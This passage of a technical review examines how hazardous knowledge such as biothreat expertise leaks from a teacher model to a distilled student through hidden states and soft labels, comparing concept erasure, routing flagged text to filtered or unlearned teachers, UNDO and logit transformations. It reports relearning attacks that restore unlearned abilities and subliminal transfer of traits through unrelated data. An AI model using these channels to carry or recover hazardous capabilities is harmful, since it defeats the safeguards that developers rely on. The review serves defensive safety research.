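The last column measures how similarly two models arrange the same images in their hidden states, with 1 meaning the same arrangement up to rotation and scale. POUR-D forgot the class almost completely as measured by accuracy, but its hidden states became hardly more similar to those of a model that had never seen the class. Simple fine-tuning on the retained images came much closer to that model. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D's similarity to it fell slightly, from 0.60 before unlearning to 0.57 after.

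The target probably explains much of this. Under neural collapse, the projection shrinks the forgotten class's states towards zero, which makes all the remaining classes equally likely. A retrained model instead places an unfamiliar image near the classes it resembles, as when the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment labelled dogs as cats or cows. A projected state can therefore hide the class and still fail the counterfactual standard.

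POUR-D also starts from the original network's weights, so it doesn't show what a newly initialized student would learn from projected states. Such a student might well relearn the class more slowly, as the Korean experiment suggests. No published study appears to have trained a new language model on a teacher's erased hidden states and then tested it for the erased knowledge.

### Limits on perfect and nonlinear erasure

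Even an ideal eraser has to discard some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that if the erased state $Z$ reveals nothing about a concept $C$, the information it keeps about the original state $X$ is bounded by

$$I(Z; X) \le H(X \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the average number of bits needed to specify the original state for someone who already knows the concept. The proof assumes a finite number of possible states, each of which determines the concept.

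If a hidden state is one of 1,024 equally likely states, it contains 10 bits of information. If half of those states are hazardous, whether a state is hazardous accounts for one bit, so the erased state can keep at most nine. If the concept instead has 256 equally common values, such as which of 256 procedures a passage describes, it accounts for eight bits and the erased state can keep at most two. Keeping more than the maximum leaks information about the concept. In the first case, for example, an erased state that keeps 9.5 bits reveals at least half a bit about whether the original was hazardous.

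An eraser could reach the nine-bit bound by pairing each of the 512 hazardous states with a harmless one and replacing both with the same output. But the bound does not depend on what the bits mean. If the pairing matched a laboratory procedure with a weather report, the output would contain nine bits of little use to a student. For some sets of states, no eraser can reach the bound.

Seeking a practical compromise, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. The method learns an orthogonal projection that makes the entire distribution of states as similar as possible across groups, using a measure of difference that is zero only when the distributions are identical. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else.

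In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, this approach could keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$. The remaining number would be 1 or −1 equally often in both groups, so no predictor of any kind could recover the concept. Hiding one bit would mean discarding half of the state. Saillenfest and Lemberger report better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods on attributes such as gender, but they regard the general problem as largely open.

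Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide a concept from all nonlinear predictors without ruining the hidden states, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a state could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

### Overlapping features

A language model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate how much erasing a hazardous feature damages a harmless one that overlaps with it. Let $u$ be the direction of the harmless feature, $v$ the direction of the hazardous one, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them. Removing $v$ by orthogonal projection shrinks the harmless feature to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its original length, which is about 44% when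 $\rho = 0.9$.

A slanted projection can delete $v$ and preserve $u$ exactly, but it has to amplify something. The part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $v$ has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The rest of $u$ lies along $v$ and disappears, so the projection has to stretch the perpendicular part back to the full length of 1. Its largest amplification is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The stretch factor is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, about 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Noise along the stretched direction grows by the same factor, and the student trains on that amplified noise. Exact separation is impossible at a cosine of 1 or −1.

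Samanta and colleagues showed the damage in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, with two of the features pointing in opposite directions. They scored detection by how often the network ranked an input with the feature above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Applying LEACE to one of those two features cut its score from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the squared error for the other, from 0.020 to 0.044.

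Their other experiments show that linear probes can miss information that remains in the hidden states. Further training on the other features weakened the target feature until a linear probe scored 0.508, which is almost chance, but a probe built from decision trees still scored 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden states cut the decision trees' score to 0.506. Because a student never matches its teacher's states exactly, distillation may also remove such faint traces. Relying on this would be unwise, since a larger student or a longer training run would match the states more closely.

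### Whether hazardous knowledge is a concept

All these erasers need labels, and hazardous knowledge is hard to label suitably. The obvious label is whether a passage is hazardous. Erasing that distinction makes it harder to tell from the hidden state that the passage is hazardous, but may leave the passage's facts in the state. Similarly, erasing the topic "capital cities" from the state after "The capital of Australia is" could leave the direction for "Canberra" in place.

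To erase the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, the developer needs a label that varies with the answer. Australia has only one capital, so the label would be constant and uncorrelated with the hidden states, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. The developer could instead label hidden states by the capital they refer to, across many countries, but erasing that concept would also remove other capitals, such as Lima and Paris.

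A large number of possible answers is also a problem. LEACE can remove up to one direction fewer than the number of labels, so erasing a concept with 5,000 possible answers could remove all 4,096 dimensions of the state. Skills are even harder to erase, because no fixed list of answers covers what a person could do with them. Concept erasure suits attributes with a few clear values, such as whether a genetic sequence comes from a virus that infects humans. Even then, it would hide the category without necessarily removing the teacher's knowledge of the sequences.

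Gender is much easier to label than biothreat knowledge, yet Gupta and colleagues dropped hidden-state matching from their bias study because they found biased representations hard to correct. A developer with an unfiltered teacher can also drop it. Most published language-model distillation doesn't match hidden states, so the student would probably lose little performance, and dropping the matching prevents hazardous knowledge from transferring through hidden states more reliably than any known eraser.

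## Switching to a filtered or unlearned teacher on flagged text

A developer who drops hidden-state matching still has to clean the teacher's soft labels. One way is to discard the teacher's predictions on dangerous text, rather than mask or adjust them, and take the targets from a safer source. The original teacher still provides the labels for all other text.

### The routing rule

The developer needs a classifier that gives each context $x$ a hazard score $c(x)$, and a threshold $\tau$ at which the context counts as flagged. The student's target is then

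$$q(\cdot \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau \\[4pt] p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } c(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

The full teacher, $p_{\text{full}}$, is trained on unfiltered text. The safe source can be a filtered teacher, an unlearned teacher or noise (equal probability for every token). An instructed teacher like that of Zhong and colleagues could also serve as the safe source. The developer can also skip the flagged positions, so that the student has no target there.

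These options differ most when some knowledge has already leaked. Suppose the student has learned Australia's capital from passages the classifier missed. The classifier flags "The capital of Australia is", and the student gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 as the next word. The table shows a target from each source, with invented numbers for the filtered and unlearned teachers. A positive gradient means Canberra's logit falls.

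| Source of the target | Canberra | Sydney | a | Melbourne | Gradient for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full teacher | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Filtered teacher | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.45 |
| Unlearned teacher | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.60 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| No target | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Skipping the position does not reduce the leaked knowledge, but training on any of the three safe targets does, which is a good reason to keep flagged text in the distillation set. The unlearned teacher in this example suppresses that knowledge too much, and a student that avoids only Canberra leaves the same trace as a badly designed mask. Noise looks reasonable here only because the vocabulary has four tokens.

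A filtered teacher makes fluent guesses about the topics removed from its training data, and many of them are wrong. One model that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A student that copied this model would write about medicine just as badly, as intended.

The two teachers should share a vocabulary, or the developer has to convert one teacher's probabilities into the other's tokens. Switching between teachers' hidden states is harder because two separately trained models represent the same feature along different directions, so a student could not match both through one projection. An unlearned teacher mostly avoids this problem because it is a modified copy of the full teacher.

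### An untrained teacher for unwanted examples

The idea of switching teachers goes back at least to *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with requests to delete personal data. Its "competent" teacher is the original model, and its "incompetent" teacher is a network with random weights. For each example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\ell)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, q) + \ell\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{random}} \,\|\, q)$$

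where $q$ is the student's prediction and $\ell$ is 1 for examples to forget and 0 for the rest. The method needs no classifier because the developer already has a list of what to delete. Training uses all the examples to be forgotten and a small sample of the others.

In one test, an image model sorted pictures into 20 broad categories, and the researchers deleted one kind of object from a category. The original model put 82% of rocket pictures in the right category, compared with 3% for a model retrained without rockets and 2% for the unlearned model, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on other images. When they deleted babies from the category of people, the retrained model still classified 82% of baby pictures correctly, because babies look like other people. The unlearned model classified 77% correctly, so random targets had not erased its general concept of a person.

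On other measures, the unlearned model did not fully match the retrained model. A membership attack gave the rocket pictures a 0.52 probability of having been in the retrained model's training data but a 0.00 probability for the unlearned model, when the two should have been similar. Chundawat and colleagues warn that a model's strange behavior on deleted examples reveals that they were deleted.

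Later tests found that much of the knowledge survived. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied the method to ten image classes, one at a time. The models recognized none of the forgotten images in eight cases and at most 18% in the other two, but an existing relearning attack restored accuracy to between 70% and 98%. *RULER* (2026) adapted the method to tables of data and found that it passed tests of the model's outputs. But when the developer deleted 1% of the data, the forgotten records lay further from the retained ones in the hidden states than they did after any of four other unlearning methods.

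In all these experiments the student started with the original model's weights, so the results are a poor guide to what a new student would learn.

### What the classifier misses

At the scale of pretraining, even an accurate classifier misses many hazardous tokens. Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens and one in a thousand is hazardous, for a total of a billion hazardous tokens. Recall is the share of that billion that the classifier flags, and the rest get through.

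| Recall | Hazardous tokens that keep the full teacher's label |
|---|---|
| 89.4% | 106 million |
| 94.1% | 59 million |
| 99% | 10 million |
| 99.9% | 1 million |

The first two rows use the F1 scores of the best token and document classifiers in Rathi and Radford's study, assuming equal precision and recall. Those classifiers detected medical text, and a narrower hazard could be easier or harder to detect.

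The number of missed tokens that would do harm is hard to estimate. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, so 10 million missed tokens scattered through a trillion might do little harm. But each missed position here supplies the full teacher's whole distribution, whereas fine-tuning on text supplies only one correct token per position. Models can also learn from a few examples. GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents, as Rathi and Radford point out.

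The classifier's misses are unlikely to be random. If its training examples contained no laboratory slang, it may miss nearly every passage written in slang, and the student would learn the content of those passages from the unfiltered teacher.

If a lower threshold made the classifier wrongly flag 1% of harmless tokens, that would be about 10 billion tokens, ten times the number of hazardous ones. The student would get useless labels for all of them if the safe source were noise, but would lose little if it were a good filtered teacher. A developer with a good filtered teacher could therefore use a much lower threshold, so that the classifier missed fewer hazardous tokens.

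Flagging every hazardous passage would still not be enough. The harmless sentence about the data centre in Z contains nothing to flag, but the full teacher's label on it reveals Y. A developer could catch such cases by running a filtered teacher alongside the full one and switching to the filtered teacher wherever the two disagree by more than a set amount. This test would miss small disagreements, and it would flag harmless positions where the two teachers differ because of chance variation in training.

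### Distilling from an unlearned teacher

The best evidence on what a new student learns from a safe teacher comes from Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). They used the safe teacher on all text, with no classifier to flag passages, so their experiments test the effect of taking targets from a safe teacher but not of switching to one only on flagged text.

The researchers worked with small versions of Google's Gemma 2 in two settings. In the first, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on about 2 billion tokens of English and Korean, and wanted to remove its Korean. In the second, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on English mixed with arithmetic, and wanted to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The arithmetic came as equations and short word problems, such as sharing 24 cookies among students who get six each.

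In their first experiment, called oracle matching, a bilingual model trained to copy an English-only teacher relearned Korean quickly, whereas a new student of the same teacher did not learn it quickly. Both students trained on Korean as well as English text, but the new student gained no head start in Korean because all its targets on Korean text came from the English-only teacher. Hazardous passages can apparently stay in a distillation set if the targets on them come from a teacher that lacks the hazardous knowledge. The developer would have to leave out the ordinary text loss on those passages, since that loss trains the student on the words themselves.

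Training a teacher on data without the hazardous material is expensive, so Lee and colleagues next tried teachers that had unlearned it through one of three methods. Gradient difference (GradDiff) makes a model's predictions worse on unwanted text while preserving them on other text. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to give every token equal probability on unwanted text. RMU pushes the model's hidden states for unwanted text towards a random vector and keeps those for other text close to their original values.

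MaxEnt and GradDiff produced quite different teachers on Korean. Before unlearning, the model's loss was 3.47 on Korean and 4.94 on English. MaxEnt raised these to 12.38 and 4.99. Equal probability over Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45, so this teacher's Korean labels were almost pure noise. GradDiff raised the Korean loss to about 35, which is far worse than guessing and means the teacher gave the correct token much less probability than most wrong ones. Such labels still contain information about the correct token, because its unusually low probability helps identify it.

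Each unlearned teacher was then distilled into a new student with random initial weights, using the same mixture of wanted and unwanted text. The relearning attack ran for up to 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, with a choice of ten learning rates. Every distilled student was more resistant to the attack than its teacher, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

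This is a large improvement, because retraining easily undoes unlearning. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning defeated three unlearning methods, including RMU, on a 7-billion-parameter model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an RMU model that regained most of its hazardous ability after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many medical tokens as undoing RMU. Lee and colleagues compare the unlearned teacher to an algebra teacher who still knows algebra but pretends not to, so the class doesn't learn it.

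However, the unlearned teacher has to closely imitate a model that lacks the knowledge. In the arithmetic setting, the RMU teacher's student relearned quickly, and the unlearning results may explain why. The table shows accuracy for some of the settings Lee and colleagues tried.

| Teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
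| GradDiff | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU, mildest setting | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, stronger setting | 52.0% | 3.5% |

None of the RMU settings tested removed multiplication while keeping addition. At the mildest setting, the teacher still answered more than a fifth of the multiplication problems correctly, which is often enough for a student to learn from it. Lee and colleagues also conclude that weak suppression lets the ability pass to the student. A teacher that fails every question can still give the right answers slightly too much probability, so developers should check its probabilities as well as its score.

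### Damaging the old weights instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights is costly if the developer did not plan to distil anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the material, damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged one. The damage replaces the weights $\theta$ with

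$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model itself. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, almost nothing of the old weights is left.

More damage made the student harder to retrain and slower to repair. On Korean, resistance to retraining and repair time rose roughly together. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model trained on filtered data and needed 60% to 80% as much computation. About 30% as much computation gave half the resistance. The choice of $\beta$ made little difference.

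"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" also applies UNDO to biology and cybersecurity knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using WMDP for testing. This is the closest published experiment to sanitizing soft labels of biothreat knowledge. Under the strongest of seven kinds of attack, the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model. However, the student was far from newly initialized, because setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to zero added no random noise and only shrank every weight by a quarter. Its relearning speed therefore depends on both what the labels carried and what the weights had kept, and these results don't separate the two.

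The researchers could not go further because they had only 300 million tokens for the repair, 0.015% of what Google used to train the model. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.35 it fell to 37%, and at 0.6 to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A developer with the original training data should do much better, though how much better is unknown.

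In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one team member doubts that any low-compute method will resist a determined attacker. On this view, a network stores an ability in weights that also support many others, so removing it means rebuilding much of the network. Damaging the network makes removal possible but does not guarantee it, so the developer still has to attack the repaired model to test whether the ability is gone. The argument is an intuition backed by repeated failures, and it does not rule out a better method.

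### Would a filter do as well?

In a comment on the June 2025 forum post announcing these results, Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author on the study of unlearned facts, asked what unlearning adds to filtering. He argued that an RMU model behaves roughly like the rule "noise if harmful, otherwise unchanged". If so, it combines a classifier and a teacher, and a developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same labelled examples, skip or add noise to the positions it flags, and distil from the full teacher on the rest. The resulting student should be much the same.

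Roger also argued that where an RMU model fails to detect a harmful passage, it should return nearly the same probabilities as the original model, so it would leak whatever the original would have leaked. He was only about 60% sure of this and asked whether anyone had tested it.

Addie Foote, a co-author of the paper, replied with the data-centre example, in which a teacher that had unlearned the site in Y might not reveal it. She thought "noise if harmful" was probably accurate, but expected the small differences on harmless text to matter a lot. The team had not run the experiment. Roger answered that RMU probably adds a large vector to the hidden state when it detects harmful text and does nothing otherwise, in which case there would be no differences on harmless text.

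The team's own figures are evidence against the "otherwise unchanged" half of his rule. Even the mildest RMU setting raised the loss on English from 4.94 to 5.46, ten times the rise under MaxEnt, and cut accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 percentage points. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a related defect, in which words from the unwanted material trigger bad answers to harmless questions that contain them. Unlearning clearly alters predictions on harmless text, but much of the change may just be damage, which doesn't necessarily remove the probability on Y.

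Foote reported two preliminary experiments in which the team removed unwanted text from the distillation set and used the full teacher on the rest. This worked with English and Korean but failed with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, where the student did well on the material it was meant to lack. Her explanation is that the wanted and unwanted stories were so alike that the teacher's labels on one kind taught the student the other, while a teacher has little reason to predict Korean when labeling English text.

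The unlearned teacher did not solve the TinyStories problem either. In a footnote to the post, the team describes making a teacher unlearn how to tell stories that involve trees, then distilling it into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning, and the team says a model trained on filtered stories would not have been. So when the contexts were alike, the ability leaked to the student both from a full teacher with a filter and from an unlearned teacher. The team gave no numbers for either experiment, so both deserve less weight than the published experiments.

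Dangerous biology resembles harmless biology much more than Korean resembles English. If Foote's explanation is right, the encouraging results with Korean are a poor guide to real hazards, and the results with stories about trees are a better guide.

The two sides also disagreed about whether unlearning is more convenient than filtering. Another author pointed out that unlearning had required labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, and that a developer can test an unlearned teacher before distilling from it, but can see a filter's effect only after training the student. Roger replied that a classifier can also learn from a small labelled set. This seems right, since Rathi and Radford trained theirs on 8.2 million tokens and then applied it to a whole corpus. Roger also doubted that testing the teacher reveals much. Unlearning is shallow, so a teacher might refuse to help with a weapon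 and still predict the relevant passages of pretraining text well. A developer would have to test the teacher on those passages directly, which takes the same work as checking a classifier.

### Using the safe teacher everywhere

A developer whose filtered teacher is as capable as the full one has little reason to switch between them. Taking every label from the filtered teacher addresses both the hazardous passages that a classifier misses and the harmless sentences that still reveal hazardous knowledge. It also removes the need for a classifier, at least at this stage.

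Routing flagged text to a safe teacher makes sense when that teacher is worse than the original. Training a filtered teacher at full size may cost too much, so the developer may have only a small one, and an unlearned teacher may have lost some general ability. If the classifier flags 1% of the text, the weaker teacher affects only 1% of the labels. The rest still come from the original teacher, so they keep their quality and any hazardous knowledge they reveal.

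A filtered teacher also tends to lose some knowledge close to the hazard. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology, though not on other sciences. The full teacher could make up this loss, but its labels are also most likely to leak hazardous knowledge on harmless biology text. To reduce this risk, a developer could use the filtered teacher to label all biology and chemistry text, and the full teacher to label history, fiction and code. The experiment with Korean gives some support for this, because the full teacher's labels were safe on text very unlike the unwanted material. The student should not share starting weights with the full teacher, because subliminal learning could then transfer the hazardous knowledge even through unrelated text.

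Developers already route between teachers for other purposes. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model with seven teachers, in which examples about risk assessment go to a guardrail teacher and each of the others goes to one of six experts. *MOPD-Router* (2026) chooses a teacher for each token to combine the teachers' abilities, and gets better results than assigning each prompt to one teacher by subject. Sanitization would have to route hazardous text away from the most expert teacher. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026), which trains the student only on selected tokens of the teacher's feedback, warns that the student may still learn parts of a teacher's unsafe behaviour when the tokens carrying it look easy to learn.

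The closest test of using the safe teacher everywhere concerns refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned to write database queries and had lost its safety training in an attack. The original model was the safety teacher for harmful requests, and the attacked model was its own teacher for database queries.

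| Teachers | Attacks that succeeded | Score on database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teacher and attacked model | 20.1% | 0.607 |
| Safety teacher only | 23.0% | 0.563 |

Dropping the attacked model made the student no safer and slightly less skilled. Replacing it with a clean teacher trained only on database queries raised the score to 0.692 and left safety about the same. On this evidence, routing to a compromised teacher is harmless as long as that teacher is used only for its own subject.

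Hazardous knowledge may affect a model's outputs on more kinds of text than a lack of safety training does. A lack of safety training shows mainly when someone makes a harmful request, so it rarely shows on database queries, but a model that understands dangerous biology uses that understanding on ordinary biology text too. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared routing with a single safe teacher for removing knowledge. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be enough for a comparison at a modest model size. One student would learn from the filtered model throughout, and another would learn from the unfiltered model on all text that a classifier passed. A relearning attack would then test both students.

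## The argument that complete removal needs an ignorant teacher

Masking, correction, erasure and routing can all leave some hazardous knowledge in the training signal. One argument implies that this is unavoidable for any method that starts from a knowledgeable teacher. It has four premises:

1. A teacher's outputs depend on everything it knows.
2. In some contexts that no filter flags, the hazardous knowledge shifts those outputs.
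3. A student can learn from the shift.
4. Removing the shift exactly requires knowing what an ignorant teacher would have predicted.

If all four hold, complete removal needs an ignorant teacher. But a developer who had such a teacher, as capable as the original, could distil from it directly and would have nothing to sanitize.

### Knowledge that seems not to affect an output

Even taken literally, the first premise is more plausible than it looks. A model stores all its knowledge in one set of weights, and training on a document changes most of them slightly. A teacher that had never read the catalogue number of a virus sample would therefore give slightly different probabilities for the next words of a nursery rhyme, though the two seem unrelated. The low-rank structure that Golowich and colleagues found is further evidence that a model's outputs in different contexts are linked.

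Rounding does not fully remove such tiny effects. Suppose a developer saves probabilities in steps of 0.01, and knowing the catalogue number changes a probability by 0.00001. The saved value will usually stay the same. But about one value in a thousand is so close to a rounding boundary that the change pushes it across, and the saved value then moves by a full 0.01. The shift therefore remains when averaged over many positions, though it may be far too small for any student to use.

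### Topics that separate cleanly

The second premise fails if the developer can isolate the hazardous topic. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from their training data, and their model lost only a little knowledge of biology. In Foote's preliminary experiment, a filter was enough to stop a student from learning Korean from a bilingual teacher. If biothreat knowledge were as separate from other subjects as Korean is from English, the teacher's labels on unflagged text would hardly depend on it.

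A developer can also set the filter to flag more documents. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, because the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of them in the corpus. At the setting they chose, precision was only 0.45, so more than half of the flagged documents were not medical.

The reply is that dangerous knowledge is often ordinary knowledge put to a dangerous use. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword lists nor coarse edits to a model's hidden states can separate them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the hidden states for hazardous and harmless requests on the same subject are similar in the early and middle layers and diverge mainly in the deeper ones.

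A filter wide enough to catch every affected label would therefore have to cover much of the surrounding science, unless the hazard is an isolated fact such as the catalogue number.

### Limited data, truncated labels and different architectures

A student might fail to learn from the shift because it is trained on too little data, the developer stores only the top few probabilities, or its architecture differs from the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests all three with small teachers trained to prefer a particular animal.

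In the soft-label experiments, each student wrote its own text, a screen removed passages that mentioned the animal, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the rest. A few hundred distinct passages, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 passages did. Truncating the teacher's distribution didn't prevent transfer either, which was strongest when the loss included only the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens out of 50,304.

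One reason is that tokens related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from both models' softmaxes sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student started from the same model, but other tokens related to the animal may have carried it.

Using different models as teacher and student weakened the effect much more. In separate experiments, students trained on number sequences written by the teacher. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

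*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences, which were used to train a Qwen student and a Llama student. After training, the Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

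A different architecture therefore reduces the leak without reliably stopping it. But a rare fact is harder to pass on than a preference for one animal, which is very little information and can affect the teacher's probabilities at many positions. The random-label experiments recovered memorized facts under artificial conditions, and *Dataset distillation for memorized data* leaves open whether its thresholds apply to deeper networks. The evidence for this premise is good for broad traits and skills but weak for isolated facts.

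### Estimating the ignorant teacher

Let $p_v(x)$ be the probability the teacher gives token $v$ in context $x$, and let $p^{\circ}_v(x)$ be the ignorant teacher's. The shift is the difference between their logarithms:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \log p_v(x) - \log p^{\circ}_v(x)$$

A developer who could calculate $\Delta$ exactly in every context could subtract it from $\log p$ and obtain the ignorant teacher's predictions. Having an exact correction is therefore equivalent to having an ignorant teacher, however the developer builds the correction. This makes the fourth premise true almost by definition, and the practical question is how closely a developer can estimate $\Delta$.

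The best counterexample is *Attribute-to-Delete*, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's outputs. For image classifiers, unlearning with these estimates came close to full retraining and took much less computation. However, that comparison leaves out the computation needed to make the estimates, which the paper treats as a one-time step spread over many deletion requests. In that step, the developer has to train many partly ignorant models, each on a different sample of the data.

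Correcting a large teacher with two small models also requires an ignorant model, though a smaller one. Unlearning doesn't, but the developer can't measure how much of the shift remains without an ignorant teacher for comparison.

The argument has a gap, because a developer can use a clean target that doesn't require an ignorant teacher. A label that gives a probability of 1 to the next word in the filtered text contains nothing from the teacher, and any developer can produce it. Training the student on these labels alone therefore always removes the teacher's hazardous knowledge completely. The argument rules out only complete removal that also keeps everything else the teacher could pass on.

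### Making recovery as costly as learning elsewhere

A developer can also accept the argument but deny that it matters. Someone who wants a model with hazardous knowledge could fine-tune either the sanitized student or a model that never had a teacher on published papers. If both routes need the same data and computation, whatever remains in the student gives an attacker no advantage. This is the outcome standard, measured by the data and computation an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues came close to meeting it in some settings with unlearned teachers, so an ignorant teacher is not always necessary.

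Suppose a control model needs 300 million tokens of hazardous text to reach a certain level of skill, and the sanitized student needs 200 million. The attacker needs a third less text because of the knowledge left in the student. A developer can measure this reduction with a relearning attack and decide whether it is acceptable, without proving that no hazardous knowledge remains.

The comparison is less useful when the material is very easy or very hard to find. If it is easy to find, even a student that matches its control may offer little protection, as with the protein models trained without viral proteins. If an attacker can't get the deleted documents or learn the material elsewhere, even a faint trace in the student could be valuable. The cost standard works best for knowledge that is public but takes a lot of text and computation to learn.

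### Removing information from the logits

Research on preventing unauthorized copying shows what happens to a student when a developer tries to remove information from soft labels. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measure how much the teacher's logits reveal about the input beyond the correct next token:

$$I(X;Z\mid Y) = H(X\mid Y) - H(X\mid Z,Y)$$

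Here $X$ is the text so far, $Z$ is the logits, and $Y$ is the correct next token. The two terms on the right are the uncertainty about the text, in bits, before and after someone who knows the correct token sees the logits.

Suppose a corpus contains two equally common sentences, "The capital of Australia is a planned city" and "The capital of Peru is a coastal city". After "is", the correct token is "a" in both. The teacher's logits favour Canberra in the first and Lima in the second, so they distinguish the two sentences, and the measure equals one bit. A label with all its probability on "a" would reduce the measure to zero, and distillation would become ordinary text training.

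Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a learned matrix to reduce this information. They train the matrix to keep the correct token probable, so that users still get good answers. They also train it to turn a stand-in student's gradient away from the one the original logits would give. By the end of training, the angle between the two gradients was about 102 degrees.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for students trained with a distillation loss called AlphaNet. All of them also trained on the correct solutions.

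| Student | Solutions only | With original logits | With transformed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.4% | 74.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 58.8% | 62.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 36.5% | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.9% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.4% | 25.8% | 23.6% |

Lost information can't fully explain the largest drop, from 62.9% to 51.0%, because that student would have scored 58.8% with no information beyond the correct tokens. The other eight points must come from labels that trained it in the wrong direction. Some students of transformed teachers also repeated themselves endlessly.

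The method also doesn't guarantee that any information disappears. Fang and colleagues prove only that the matrix cannot increase their measure. Doubling every logit, for example, leaves the measure unchanged because halving the logits undoes it. Almost all matrices of the kind they use can also be undone, so anyone with the saved labels and the matrix could probably recover the original predictions.

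Their measure also doesn't distinguish hazardous knowledge from anything else. If the teacher wrongly believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, its logits would still distinguish the two sentences, and the measure would still be one bit. An ignorant teacher's logits would carry information about the text too. Reducing the measure to zero therefore removes the secret along with everything else that soft labels add.

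Based on the table, giving up the teacher's probabilities would lower the Qwen students' scores by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points and barely change the Llama students' scores. A developer should measure this difference before building a sanitization system, because dropping the soft labels may be the easiest way to close the channel.

Making the logits harder to learn from can also harm the teacher. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the transformation lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter student trained with the ordinary KL loss from 50.8% to 44.0%. Putting more weight on turning the gradient generally weakened students further, but too much weight noticeably reduced the teacher's accuracy.

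### Why blocking one topic is harder than blocking everything

A company that wants to prevent copying needs its teacher to answer users well and doesn't mind if the student fails at everything, whereas a developer who sanitizes labels needs the student to do well on every topic except the hazardous one.

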